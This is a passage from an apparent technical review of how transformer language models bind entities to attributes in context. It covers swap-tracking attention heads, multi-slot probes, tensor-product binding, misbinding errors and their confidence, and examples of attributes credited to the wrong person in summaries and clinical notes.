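In ordinary documents, other text usually separates the facts in a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B with filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The balance between the mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one gained slightly more influence but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and was stronger in the second half.

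They suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text (the "lost in the middle" effect). *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the demands of training tasks, not to a true loss of information. In its experiments, tasks that required recalling information over long spans made models favour the beginning, and tasks weighted towards recent information made them favour the end. Training on both produced the dip in the middle. The two explanations are compatible, because training could favour the ends of a text by making positional pointers more precise there.

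### Which wrong answers should a model give?

In an ordinary question, all three pointers indicate the same group, so the right answer gets support from all three terms of the formula, while wrong answers get support only from the spread of the positional term. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is about the tenth of 20 groups, with $w_{\text{pos}} = 20$, $\sigma = 2$ and no reflexive term. Without a lexical term either, the right answer has a probability of 32% and each neighbouring group's item has 20%. A lexical weight of 4 raises the right answer to 96% and lowers each neighbour to about 1%. If filler reduced that weight to 1, the right answer would fall to 57% and each neighbour would rise to 13%.

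So errors should be most common in the middle of long lists, especially when filler text separates the groups, and the wrong answer should usually come from a nearby group. For example, a model asked what Pete loves should name the food of the person just before or after him more often than a food from the other end of the list. The formula can't predict whether the model would answer with a person instead, because it only compares items of the kind the question asks for.

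The errors that models make without any intervention give mixed support. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* tested models on lists that assign a task to each entity, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question about one of the assignments. An item's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong. Given one item the model got wrong and one it got right, position alone identified the wrong one 59% to 84% of the time across seven models, compared with 50% for guessing. But the wrong answer came from a neighbouring position no more often than chance would predict, and similarity between the entities' vectors didn't identify the wrong answer either.

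The filler may account for part of the disagreement. The models in this study did best on the earliest items and didn't recover at the end of the list, perhaps because the filler separated the last items from the question. Across 12 models, the same filler also reduced accuracy by a median of about 14 percentage points when there was only one pair to remember, and confusion between neighbours can't cause those errors. The study also tested only the account's positional mechanism, not its lexical and reflexive ones.

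The interventions themselves could also have caused the clustering around the right place, since it comes from runs in which researchers made the pointers conflict. A model's ordinary mistakes may have other causes. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* notes that accuracy alone can't distinguish a lost pair from a failed lookup. A model that keeps every pair but finds only half of them gets the same score as one that keeps half and finds them all. Gemma-2-2B answered about 98% of the questions correctly in the tests where the three mechanisms are clearest, so there are few natural errors to compare with the formula.

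## What happens when bindings change or two fall on one word?

Unlike the lists in the previous experiments, the facts in ordinary texts can change. If Ann has the pie and Pete has the jam, and they then swap plates, a reader has to know that Ann now has the jam. A transformer can't go back and correct the tags at "pie" and "jam", so it can only record the change in the vectors at later tokens.

### The box task

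*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the task behind much of the research on changing bindings. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, each holding up to three objects. It then describes up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. The model completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and its answer is correct only if it names exactly the objects in that box.

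They designed the task after reanalysing an earlier experiment, in which a probe had correctly read the contents of 75% to 76% of the beakers in a similar puzzle. In 87.6% of those cases, the beaker's contents had not changed or it ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in only 3.1% of the remaining cases.

On the box task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's original contents. The best GPT-3.5 model, which was also trained on code, still gave exactly the right contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the same box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared open models on the same task. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, did much better. On a slightly reworded version with two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 91% after one operation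 on the box and 57% after seven.

The format probably makes the task harder than ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, however many objects moved. Human readers who answered in their own words got 87% right when there was one object in one place, but 65% when three objects moved among three places. The comparison favors the models, because the readers had at most 40 seconds per story, while a model can attend to the whole text as it answers. Asking where an object is is also easier than asking what a box contains, because the last sentence that moves the object is often enough to locate it, while the contents of a box can depend on several sentences.

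### Two ways to handle a swap

Oh and Demberg added a swap operation to the box task. In a typical text, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R. The question is what Box R contains, and the answer is the sock.

A model could rewrite the whole state as soon as it reads the instruction, so that the vectors after the swap contain a new list: sock in R, rabbit in S, toy in T. Oh and Demberg call this a global state update. Or it could leave the old pairs alone, store only the fact that R and S have changed places, and apply that fact when a question mentions a box. They call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding. If boxes R, S and T have binding IDs 1, 2 and 3, a swap of boxes $i$ and $j$ then amounts to a rule for changing the ID before the lookup:

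$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \ \text{ for every other box}$$

For a question about Box R, the model starts with 1, changes it to 2, and retrieves the object whose original tag is 2.

Both methods give the same answers, so Oh and Demberg used patching to distinguish them in Gemma-2-9B. They compared pairs of texts that differed in one item and transplanted vectors between them, one position and layer at a time. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sock's first mention. If the model had written a new list after the swap, this information should have passed through the new entry for Box R. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap instruction onwards.

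They also transplanted the vector at the full stop after the swap instruction. If that vector contained a complete new list, the transplant should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only one. Transplanting the vector at the last token before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect on all the boxes. Either hypothesis would predict this second result, because the answer has to reach the last token. The result at the full stop is more informative, although transplanting a single token's vector could miss a list spread over several tokens of the instruction.

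### The heads that carry out the swap

Gemma-2-9B has 672 attention heads. Oh and Demberg looked for a small set that could handle the swap by itself, using a form of patching that changes a head's output only on its way to particular later heads. They ended up with 38 heads, in four groups:

1. One head passes on information about the swap.
2. Nine heads use it to attend to the box whose original contents are now the answer.
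3. Seventeen heads pick up the binding information from there and bring it to the last token. These are the heads whose attention weights redirected the answer in the experiment on pointers and addresses.
4. Eleven heads use it to attend to the object and copy the word into the answer.

To test the set, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over many texts. The table shows how often each model still preferred the right object to the others in the text, with random sets of the same number of heads for comparison:

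| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy with these heads | Full model | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Guessing among three objects would give 0.33, so the random sets were almost useless. The 38 heads in Gemma-2-9B favoured the right object by less than the full model did, with an average margin of 2.76 logits instead of 8.87. Other heads therefore normally strengthen the answer, even if they rarely change which object the model picks.

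The models differ in how the third group of heads finds its target. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg changed the binding ID in these heads' queries by adding the average difference between two IDs. This multiplied the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair by about 14. Changing the IDs in the keys multiplied the ratio by about 8. Changing both left it almost unchanged, as expected if the heads match a pointer in the query with an address in the key.

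In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the keys multiplied the relative attention by 3.3, and changing both keys and queries multiplied it by 2.7. Changing only the queries had little effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. The queries must contain something that selects the right box, perhaps in a form that a simple average difference doesn't capture. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern as Gemma-2-9B, but the effects were so small that only one of the four models shows clear evidence of matching.

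Most of these experiments used three boxes and one swap. Oh and Demberg repeated the tracing with five boxes and a second, distracting swap, and got similar results. They did not test chains of swaps in which each depends on the one before, which are much harder to resolve at the question. Suppose R and S swap, and then S and T swap. Box R ends up with the sock. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up with the toy. To find what is in a box, the model would have to apply the rules from the last swap back to the first:

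$$k' = \rho_1(\rho_2(k))$$

Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a model that takes one step at a time would need more layers for a longer chain. A model that kept an up-to-date list could read off the answer directly.

### Operations that name their objects

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found no sign of an up-to-date list. They used the original operations, up to 12 per text, and mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether the object was in the box the question asked about. Both used the vector at the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right nearly 90% of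 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

By that point the model no longer needs the contents of the other boxes, so it may have discarded them. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed for each box's contents at the operation that had just changed it. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. But the researchers probed only the last layer, where vectors mostly serve to predict the next word, so an earlier layer might have given better results.

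Once it sees the question, the model seems to gather the relevant operations in parallel rather than apply them one after another to the original contents as it moves up through the layers. If it applied them in sequence, probes should find a box's earlier states in earlier layers, but those states were most readable in roughly the same layers as the final one. Small models that other researchers fine-tuned on sequences of rearrangements did combine them layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because their own operations name the objects, so the model can find them without keeping track of the state. That can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg's swap instruction names only boxes, and their models also seem to wait for the question.

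### A removal that isn't tied to its box

When an operation puts a new object in a box, CodeLlama-13B finds it much as it finds the original contents, with a lookup based on order. It handles removal differently. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read the jar's removal from the vectors at both "jar" and the box number. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar among the box's contents again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect, even though the probes had been more accurate there.

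The model therefore seems to mark the jar as gone without tying the removal to Box 2. The original task doesn't reveal this, because each object occurs in only one box, and removing it from there is the same as removing it from the world. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the difference matters, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
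|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The text about the hat is the weakest evidence, since a cooperative reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. That assumption can't explain errors about the two pills, where the model has to bind the removal to one pill and not the other. The larger model made fewer errors on all three, and almost none when the object came back.

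Erasing the mark at the best single layer fixed between 59% and 74% of the errors about the hat and the pills, but only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's errors about the peach. For the peach, the model must also work out that the peach went into Box 0 after the removal, and erasing the mark doesn't give the model that information.

### Two people in one vector

In these texts, each pair has its own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single vector can also hold information about two people at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They examined the vectors at the full stops in layer 45 of 64.

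An ordinary probe is a poor tool for this, because a vector might represent "this person is brave" and "the previous person was brave" in different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several probes together, along with a component that learns when to use each one. They call this a multi-slot probe. To predict the trait of character $e$ from a vector $h$, it computes

$$p_e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^{\top} h\Big), \qquad \alpha_e = \text{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h)$$

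Each matrix $W_k$ is a probe for one slot, and all the characters share it. The matrix $R_e$ determines how much weight each slot gets for character $e$. The training does not specify what any slot is for.

With one slot, the probe identified the right trait 29.7% of the time, averaged over the current character and all earlier ones. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. One slot specialised in the character that the text was currently describing, and another in the character just before. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read largely different directions of the vector. Characters further back were much harder to read, except for the first in the list.

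The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots follow the order of the descriptions, so neither is permanently tied to the user or the assistant. Including a second slot also improved probes in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.3 70B, but Bogdan and Lindsey studied what the slots do only in Qwen3-32B.

### What the model uses the second slot for

Suppose a text describes Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine in that order, with one short sentence each, such as "Alice is tall" or "Bob is cool". To answer "Who came after Alice?", the model could look for a vector that marks Alice as the previous person. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by swapping Alice and Carol in a second text, so that David came after Alice, and transplanting the vectors at Bob's and David's sentences from that text into the first. Those sentences have the same words in both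 texts, so the transplant changed only what their vectors contained about earlier sentences. It moved the model's answer from Bob towards David, mainly through the attention keys. The model therefore uses the prior-entity slot to find who comes next.

The model also uses the slot to detect conflicts between neighbours. The researchers asked it whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, and added a direction for "the previous person was uncool" to the vector at "cool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict when they added the direction at the input to the MLP layers, but not when they added it to the keys and values. The MLP layers at "cool" apparently compare the two traits.

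Simple recall gave the opposite result. In one test, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Transplanting vectors from Alice's own sentence in a text where she was tall made the model more likely to answer "yes", but transplanting them from Bob's sentence in that text had almost no effect. In another test, the model had to name the tall character, and again only the vectors in the characters' own sentences affected the answer. A probe can decode Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't use those tokens to recall it.

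In both recall tests, Alice's own sentence was still available, so the model didn't need a second copy. The tests show which source the model normally uses, but not whether it could use the copy if that sentence were unavailable.

### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Bogdan and Lindsey found a sentence in which the model might have to bind two pairs at one word. In the example "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" comes at the end of the first sentence, so the vector at "food" is the first that can connect food with either Alice's preparing or Bob's consuming.

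Binding tags don't solve this problem if the model simply adds them. Treat each name as an entity and each verb as its attribute, and use Feng and Steinhardt's formula, in which a vector is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the tag. If the vector at "food" collects both pairs, it is

$$h = f(\text{food}) + \big[f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1)\big] + \big[f_A(\text{prepares}) + b_A(1)\big] + \big[f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2)\big] + \big[f_A(\text{consumes}) + b_A(2)\big]$$

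For "Alice consumes and Bob prepares food", the two verbs exchange tags:

$$h' = f(\text{food}) + \big[f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1)\big] + \big[f_A(\text{consumes}) + b_A(1)\big] + \big[f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2)\big] + \big[f_A(\text{prepares}) + b_A(2)\big]$$

Both sums have the same nine terms, so $h = h'$. The brackets show which tag belongs to which word, but addition doesn't preserve brackets. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) gives the general rule:

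$$(a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d)$$

This is the superposition problem again. Because the two vectors are identical, no probe could tell them apart, nor could any later layer that had only this vector. The tags work in "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" because each tagged word has its own token, and attention can pick out one token at a time.

Multiplication removes the ambiguity. If the model binds each name to its verb with Smolensky's tensor product before adding, the difference between the two sentences is

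$$(\text{Alice} \otimes \text{prepares} + \text{Bob} \otimes \text{consumes}) - (\text{Alice} \otimes \text{consumes} + \text{Bob} \otimes \text{prepares}) = (\text{Alice} - \text{Bob}) \otimes (\text{prepares} - \text{consumes})$$

This is zero only if the names or the verbs have identical vectors. Separate slots would also work. Suppose one matrix, $M_1$, writes the first pair into the vector and another, $M_2$, writes the second. Exchanging the verbs then changes the sum by $(M_1 - M_2)(\text{consumes} - \text{prepares})$, which is generally not zero. Unlike an added tag, a slot changes the direction that represents the word, so the sum preserves which slot each word is in.

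Networks can learn a multiplicative code when they have to fit several objects into one vector. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small transformers to match scenes containing up to two objects with descriptions of those objects. Transformers that saw enough different objects in training could recognise objects with new combinations of features. The researchers then tried to predict each scene's vector from a list of its features. When their formula only added up the features, probes could read from the predicted vectors which features were present, but not which belonged together. Including products of features largely fixed this. Across about 500 trained models, those that handled new objects best also tended to fit the product formula best. These were embedding models trained on artificial scenes, so chatbots may bind features differently.

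### Which models get it right?

Bogdan and Lindsey tested a range of models on 100 variations of the sentence about food and drinks, with four questions about each. They wrote the beginning of each answer, for example "Alice is the one who prepares", and checked whether the model's next word was the right object. They excluded answers that were neither of the two objects, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

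Qwen3-32B barely did better than that. Much larger or stronger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, also made regular mistakes, and so did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

An accuracy of 75% on this test is not a partial success at holding two pairs. Suppose a model keeps only the nearest pair for each object, so that it knows Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It gets both questions about consuming right and guesses on both questions about preparing:

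$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

So a model can reach 75% without ever keeping two pairs on one word. Only scores clearly above 75% suggest that it has recovered both pairs.

Two other forms of the sentence help locate the difficulty. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), so they could handle the names, verbs and objects. Models also did much better than on the original when the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob."). This form is just as compressed and still has two people sharing one object, but "food" comes before both names, so the vector at each name can hold its own pair.

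The results fit the idea that models struggle to keep two pairs on one word. But sentences in which two verbs share an object at the end are rare in ordinary writing, so models may instead do worse on them because they have had less practice with them than with "prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Bogdan and Lindsey didn't examine any model's vectors while it processed these sentences, so they can't say whether the pairs were missing from the vector at "food" or present but unused.

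They suggest three ways the successful models might manage. The models might combine each name and verb into a single direction, as in the tensor product. They might keep the pairs in separate slots and, unlike Qwen3-32B in the recall tests, retrieve facts from both. Or they might avoid having to hold both pairs in one vector by putting one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop. A two-step lookup would also avoid this. The model could find the "prepares" that goes with Alice, identify its sentence as the first, and then retrieve that sentence's object.

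The test also required the model to produce the object as its next word, so it could not reason in writing first. A reasoning model often restates the sentence as "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food" before it answers, which gives each pair its own tokens.

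## How does a binding failure become a confident falsehood?

Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam. A model that confuses their foods will usually still give a plausible answer. Asked what Pete loves, it may answer "pie", which is a food mentioned in the text, and "Pete loves pie" reads as well as "Pete loves jam". To find the mistake, a reader has to check the pair against the text. A program that only checks whether "Pete" and "pie" both occur there would miss it.

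The way models look things up helps explain this. In the stories about Bob and Carla, a pointer to the wrong place made the model name the other drink, not a character or a container. The later layers then received information about a drink, as they would after a correct lookup.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, measured how often wrong answers come from the prompt. Their lists give each of 46 categories a value, such as impressionism for visual art, then replace it again and again, until each category has had up to 300 values. The model must give either the first value or the latest one. Across 54 models, the researchers sorted about 15,000 errors:

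| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that is not in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the models gave a wrong value, more than 90% of the time it was a real value of the right category from the wrong point in the list, and they almost never invented one. The low rate of confusion between categories is less impressive than it looks, because general knowledge is enough to rule out a harpsichord as a kind of visual art. It wouldn't help a model match the people in a list with their favourite foods.

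Studies that count only invented attributes would miss these errors. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns questions about images, therefore counts attributes that belong to another object in the image separately from those that belong to no object in it. A model that rarely invents attributes can still often assign them to the wrong object.

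### Not answering and answering wrongly

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting such a question wrong. In its competing-variables task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with $k$ tokens of filler after each. The prompt ends with a question about KEY1 and the start of the answer, so the next token should be "apple". About 50 short words count as candidate answers. If the model's top token is not one of them, but a punctuation mark, for example, the model has not given the right kind of answer. If the top token is "banana", the model has given the right kind of answer but chosen the wrong word.

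Two margins between logits measure this. Let $C$ be the set of candidates, $V$ the right one and $z(x)$ the logit of token $x$. The gate margin is the lead of the best candidate over the best token that isn't a candidate:

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

The value margin is the lead of the right candidate over the best wrong one:

$$\text{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

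A misbound answer has a positive gate margin and a negative value margin. As an invented example, suppose "banana" has a logit of 10, "apple" has 8, and everything else has 4 or less. If the best non-candidate is at 4, the gate margin is 6 and the value margin is −2. The probability of "banana" is then about

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{8}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

This leaves out all the other tokens, which is safe only if most of their logits are far below 4. About 400 tokens with logits of exactly 4 would together have as much probability as "banana". If the other logits are low enough, a wrong answer that leads the right one by two logits gets 88% of the probability.

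The table shows how four models did on the task, with 800 trials each:

| Model | Filler ($k$) | Correct | Share of errors that were wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 27.6% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98% |

Karim and colleagues summarise the range as 65% to 100%, which leaves out the 60% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 100% for Gemma is based on about four errors.

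The kind of error also depends heavily on the filler. In these runs, the filler repeated the rival word 12 times to provoke wrong choices. When it instead repeated a single neutral token, 79% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors at 256 tokens were non-answers, as were all of its errors at 1,024 tokens. So long prompts sometimes make small models stop answering rather than choose the wrong item.

Repeating the rival word isn't enough to produce a wrong choice. In another task, the prompt contained only one assignment and repeated the rival word in the filler. At 256 tokens or more, over 99% of the errors were non-answers. The model seems to answer with the rival word mainly when the prompt assigns that word to something, as one would expect of a binding failure.

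The researchers also ran the same assignments with random filler, which the models handled correctly, and patched parts of those runs into the failed ones. Replacing the output of a single late attention layer recovered up to 18% of the right answer's lost lead in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. In Gemma, one head favoured the rival and another worked against it. Patching some late MLP layers lowered the right answer's lead, and the researchers conclude that late MLP layers corrupt the binding. But if inserting a layer's output from the successful run lowered the lead, that layer was helping the right answer more in the failed run than in the successful one, so it can't be the cause of the failure.

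### Restating the pair

If the original pair is too far from the question, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct pair into the filler every 128 tokens, so a copy was always nearby. At 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

Restating the right value worked less well on other tasks. In a second task, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. Restating it raised Qwen's accuracy from 0% to 76% at 1,024 tokens. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 92% at that distance but stayed near 0% at 2,048. The researchers attribute the failure at 2,048 to the model no longer answering with any of the candidate values, but its average value margin was also still negative, so it hadn't recovered the right choice either. In a more natural task built from notes, restating the value raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy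 from 82% to 100% at 2,048 tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 43% to 60%.

Restating the pair gives the model an easier lookup but doesn't repair the lookup of the original. It also requires someone to know in advance which pair the question will be about and to restate it correctly. The researchers designed two controls, one that restates something irrelevant and one that restates the wrong pair, but report results for neither. The second would be especially interesting, because a model that has just written "Pete loves pie" has in effect restated the wrong pair. That copy would be closer than the original to any later question about Pete.

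### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues describe these errors as failures to use information that the model has. They state this in terms of mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much learning $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. If 50 candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and learning the answer removes all of it. Let $H$ be the vector at the last token in the final layer and $Y$ the candidate with the highest logit. Then

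$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

They call $\eta$ the routing efficiency. It can't exceed 1, because the model computes $Y$ from $H$. A value near 0 would mean that the vector identifies the right answer but the model doesn't use that information to choose.

Their evidence that $\eta$ is low comes from a linear probe. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right candidate first in 26% of trials. When it ranked a wrong candidate first, the probe still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess among 50 candidates. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's recovery rate fell to 39%.

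The 2% chance rate is too low a baseline, because only two of the 50 candidates have a key in the prompt. A probe that detected those two words, but not which one belonged to KEY1, could get 50% right by guessing between them. Narrowing 50 candidates to two accounts for $\ln 25$, or 3.2 of the 3.9 nats, and the binding accounts for only the remaining 0.7. In the task with three values for one key, the probe got 35% at 256 tokens, while guessing among the three would give 33%.

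The 74% exceeds 50%, but the rival word occurred 12 extra times in the filler, so the probe might have distinguished the two words by frequency. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a control that rules out such shortcuts, so their results are better evidence that some failed trials retain the correct binding.

The framework also gives a cost for overcoming a bias. Suppose a model favours recent words so strongly that, without the line about KEY1, it would pick the right word only 5% of the time. Karim and colleagues estimate this baseline by replacing the value with the word "REDACTED" and leaving everything else in place. To move from a baseline of $q$ to an accuracy of $p$, the model needs at least

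$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

nats of evidence from the prompt. For $q = 0.05$ and $p = 0.9$ this is

$$0.9 \ln 18 + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.60 - 0.23 \approx 2.4$$

or 3.4 bits. (They print 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits for the same example, which is a slip.) A model with no preference between two words, for which $q = 0.5$, would need only 0.37 nats. So a pair that is clear enough for an unbiased model may be far too weak for a biased one.

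The bias doesn't always favour recent items. In Chattaraj and Raj's experiment, all 39 models with complete results recalled the first value better than the latest. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. *Unable to Forget* (2025), which also asked for the latest value, found that when there were few earlier values, wrong answers were usually values from just before the correct one. The rival words in Karim and colleagues' filler may have caused part of the preference for recent items they observed.

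### Are misbound answers really confident?

A confident falsehood could be one to which the model gives a high probability, or one that it states without any sign of doubt. The second can happen without the first, because a model that always picks its most probable word will write the same sentence whether "banana" has a probability of 51% or 99%.

The margins give a rough idea of the probabilities. If the best candidate leads the best non-candidate by the gate margin, its probability is at most $1/(1 + e^{-\text{GateGap}})$. For Qwen2.5-3B with 256 tokens of filler, the average gate margin was 0.56, which allows a probability of at most 64%. With 1,024 tokens, the average was 1.79, which allows up to 86%. But the average value margin at 1,024 tokens was −10.1, which makes the wrong word about 24,000 times as probable as the right one. The model therefore assigned considerable probability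 to not answering and almost none to the correct answer, so sampling several answers and taking the most common one would not have helped.

Other evidence suggests that output probabilities often do help identify wrong answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues compared several ways of detecting wrong answers in their 16 models, including the entropy of the output, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words. A score that also used a probe did better than entropy by only 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. This compares how well the methods rank answers, so it doesn't show how probable a typical misbound answer is. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

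Research on errors in general supports the same conclusion. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that the models could answer correctly in other circumstances. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. That is enough to be a problem, though most of the errors were made with less certainty. The questions concerned facts stored in the weights, and nobody seems to have run a similar study on bindings in a prompt.

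Asking the model whether it is sure is less promising. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models assigned to their own answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were right. Models assigned some wrong answers close to 0% confidence when the user had supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. Models also seldom indicate that they have lost track. When Chattaraj and Raj's models gave no value, they explicitly declined to answer in 8.6% of cases when asked for the latest value and in none when asked for the first.

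The evidence supports a weaker claim than the phrase "confident falsehood" suggests. Misbound answers nearly always sound certain, but it is still unclear how often the model's probabilities favor them as strongly as the wording implies.

### Swapped facts in summaries and medical notes

All of these experiments use artificial lists. In ordinary use, the same kind of mistake would appear as a summary that credits a remark to the wrong person, or a medical note that attributes someone else's illness to the patient. Finding such errors is easier than showing that a binding failure caused them.

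The most useful measurements come from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and trained annotators marked the errors. Two of the error categories are close to binding failures. "Wrong linking" means the summary combines items from the conversation incorrectly, as when "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes "roasted potato and beet salad". "Speaker misattribution" means it swaps the speakers. Most types of hallucination, the paper's general term for unfaithful content, each appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries.

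Those rates are high for conversations of 4 to 20 turns, which are much shorter than the prompts on which models fail in the artificial tasks. The conversations also had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". Load alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the rates. But a summary has to compress several turns into one sentence, which can put two pairs close together, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food".

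Wrong links were also hard for other models to spot. The researchers asked four models whether each summary contained a given type of error, and scored them on a scale where guessing gets 50%. On wrong links, GPT-5 scored 69%, Qwen2.5 32B 58%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54% and Llama 3.1 70B 53%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 73% on explanations added from outside the conversation. This fits the idea that a wrong link is harder to notice than an invention. However, the models did even worse on changed meanings, and newer models may do better.

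Several medical studies describe such mistakes in notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported a draft that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history. They also described a second draft that included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy orders, which the system had picked up when a nurse came into the room. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* lists attribution errors as one of five types of error in psychiatric notes that a language model had rewritten in everyday language.

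The error about the spouse's transplant may not be a binding failure. These systems first turn speech into a transcript with a label for each speaker, then write the note from it. If the transcript attributes the spouse's words to the patient, even a language model with flawless binding will put the transplant in the patient's history. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how family history can become personal history in this way, and notes that the result may read naturally. Earlier studies cited in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found that 1.8% to 13.9% of words were attributed to the wrong speaker. The psychiatric notes are better evidence in this respect because the model started from written text.

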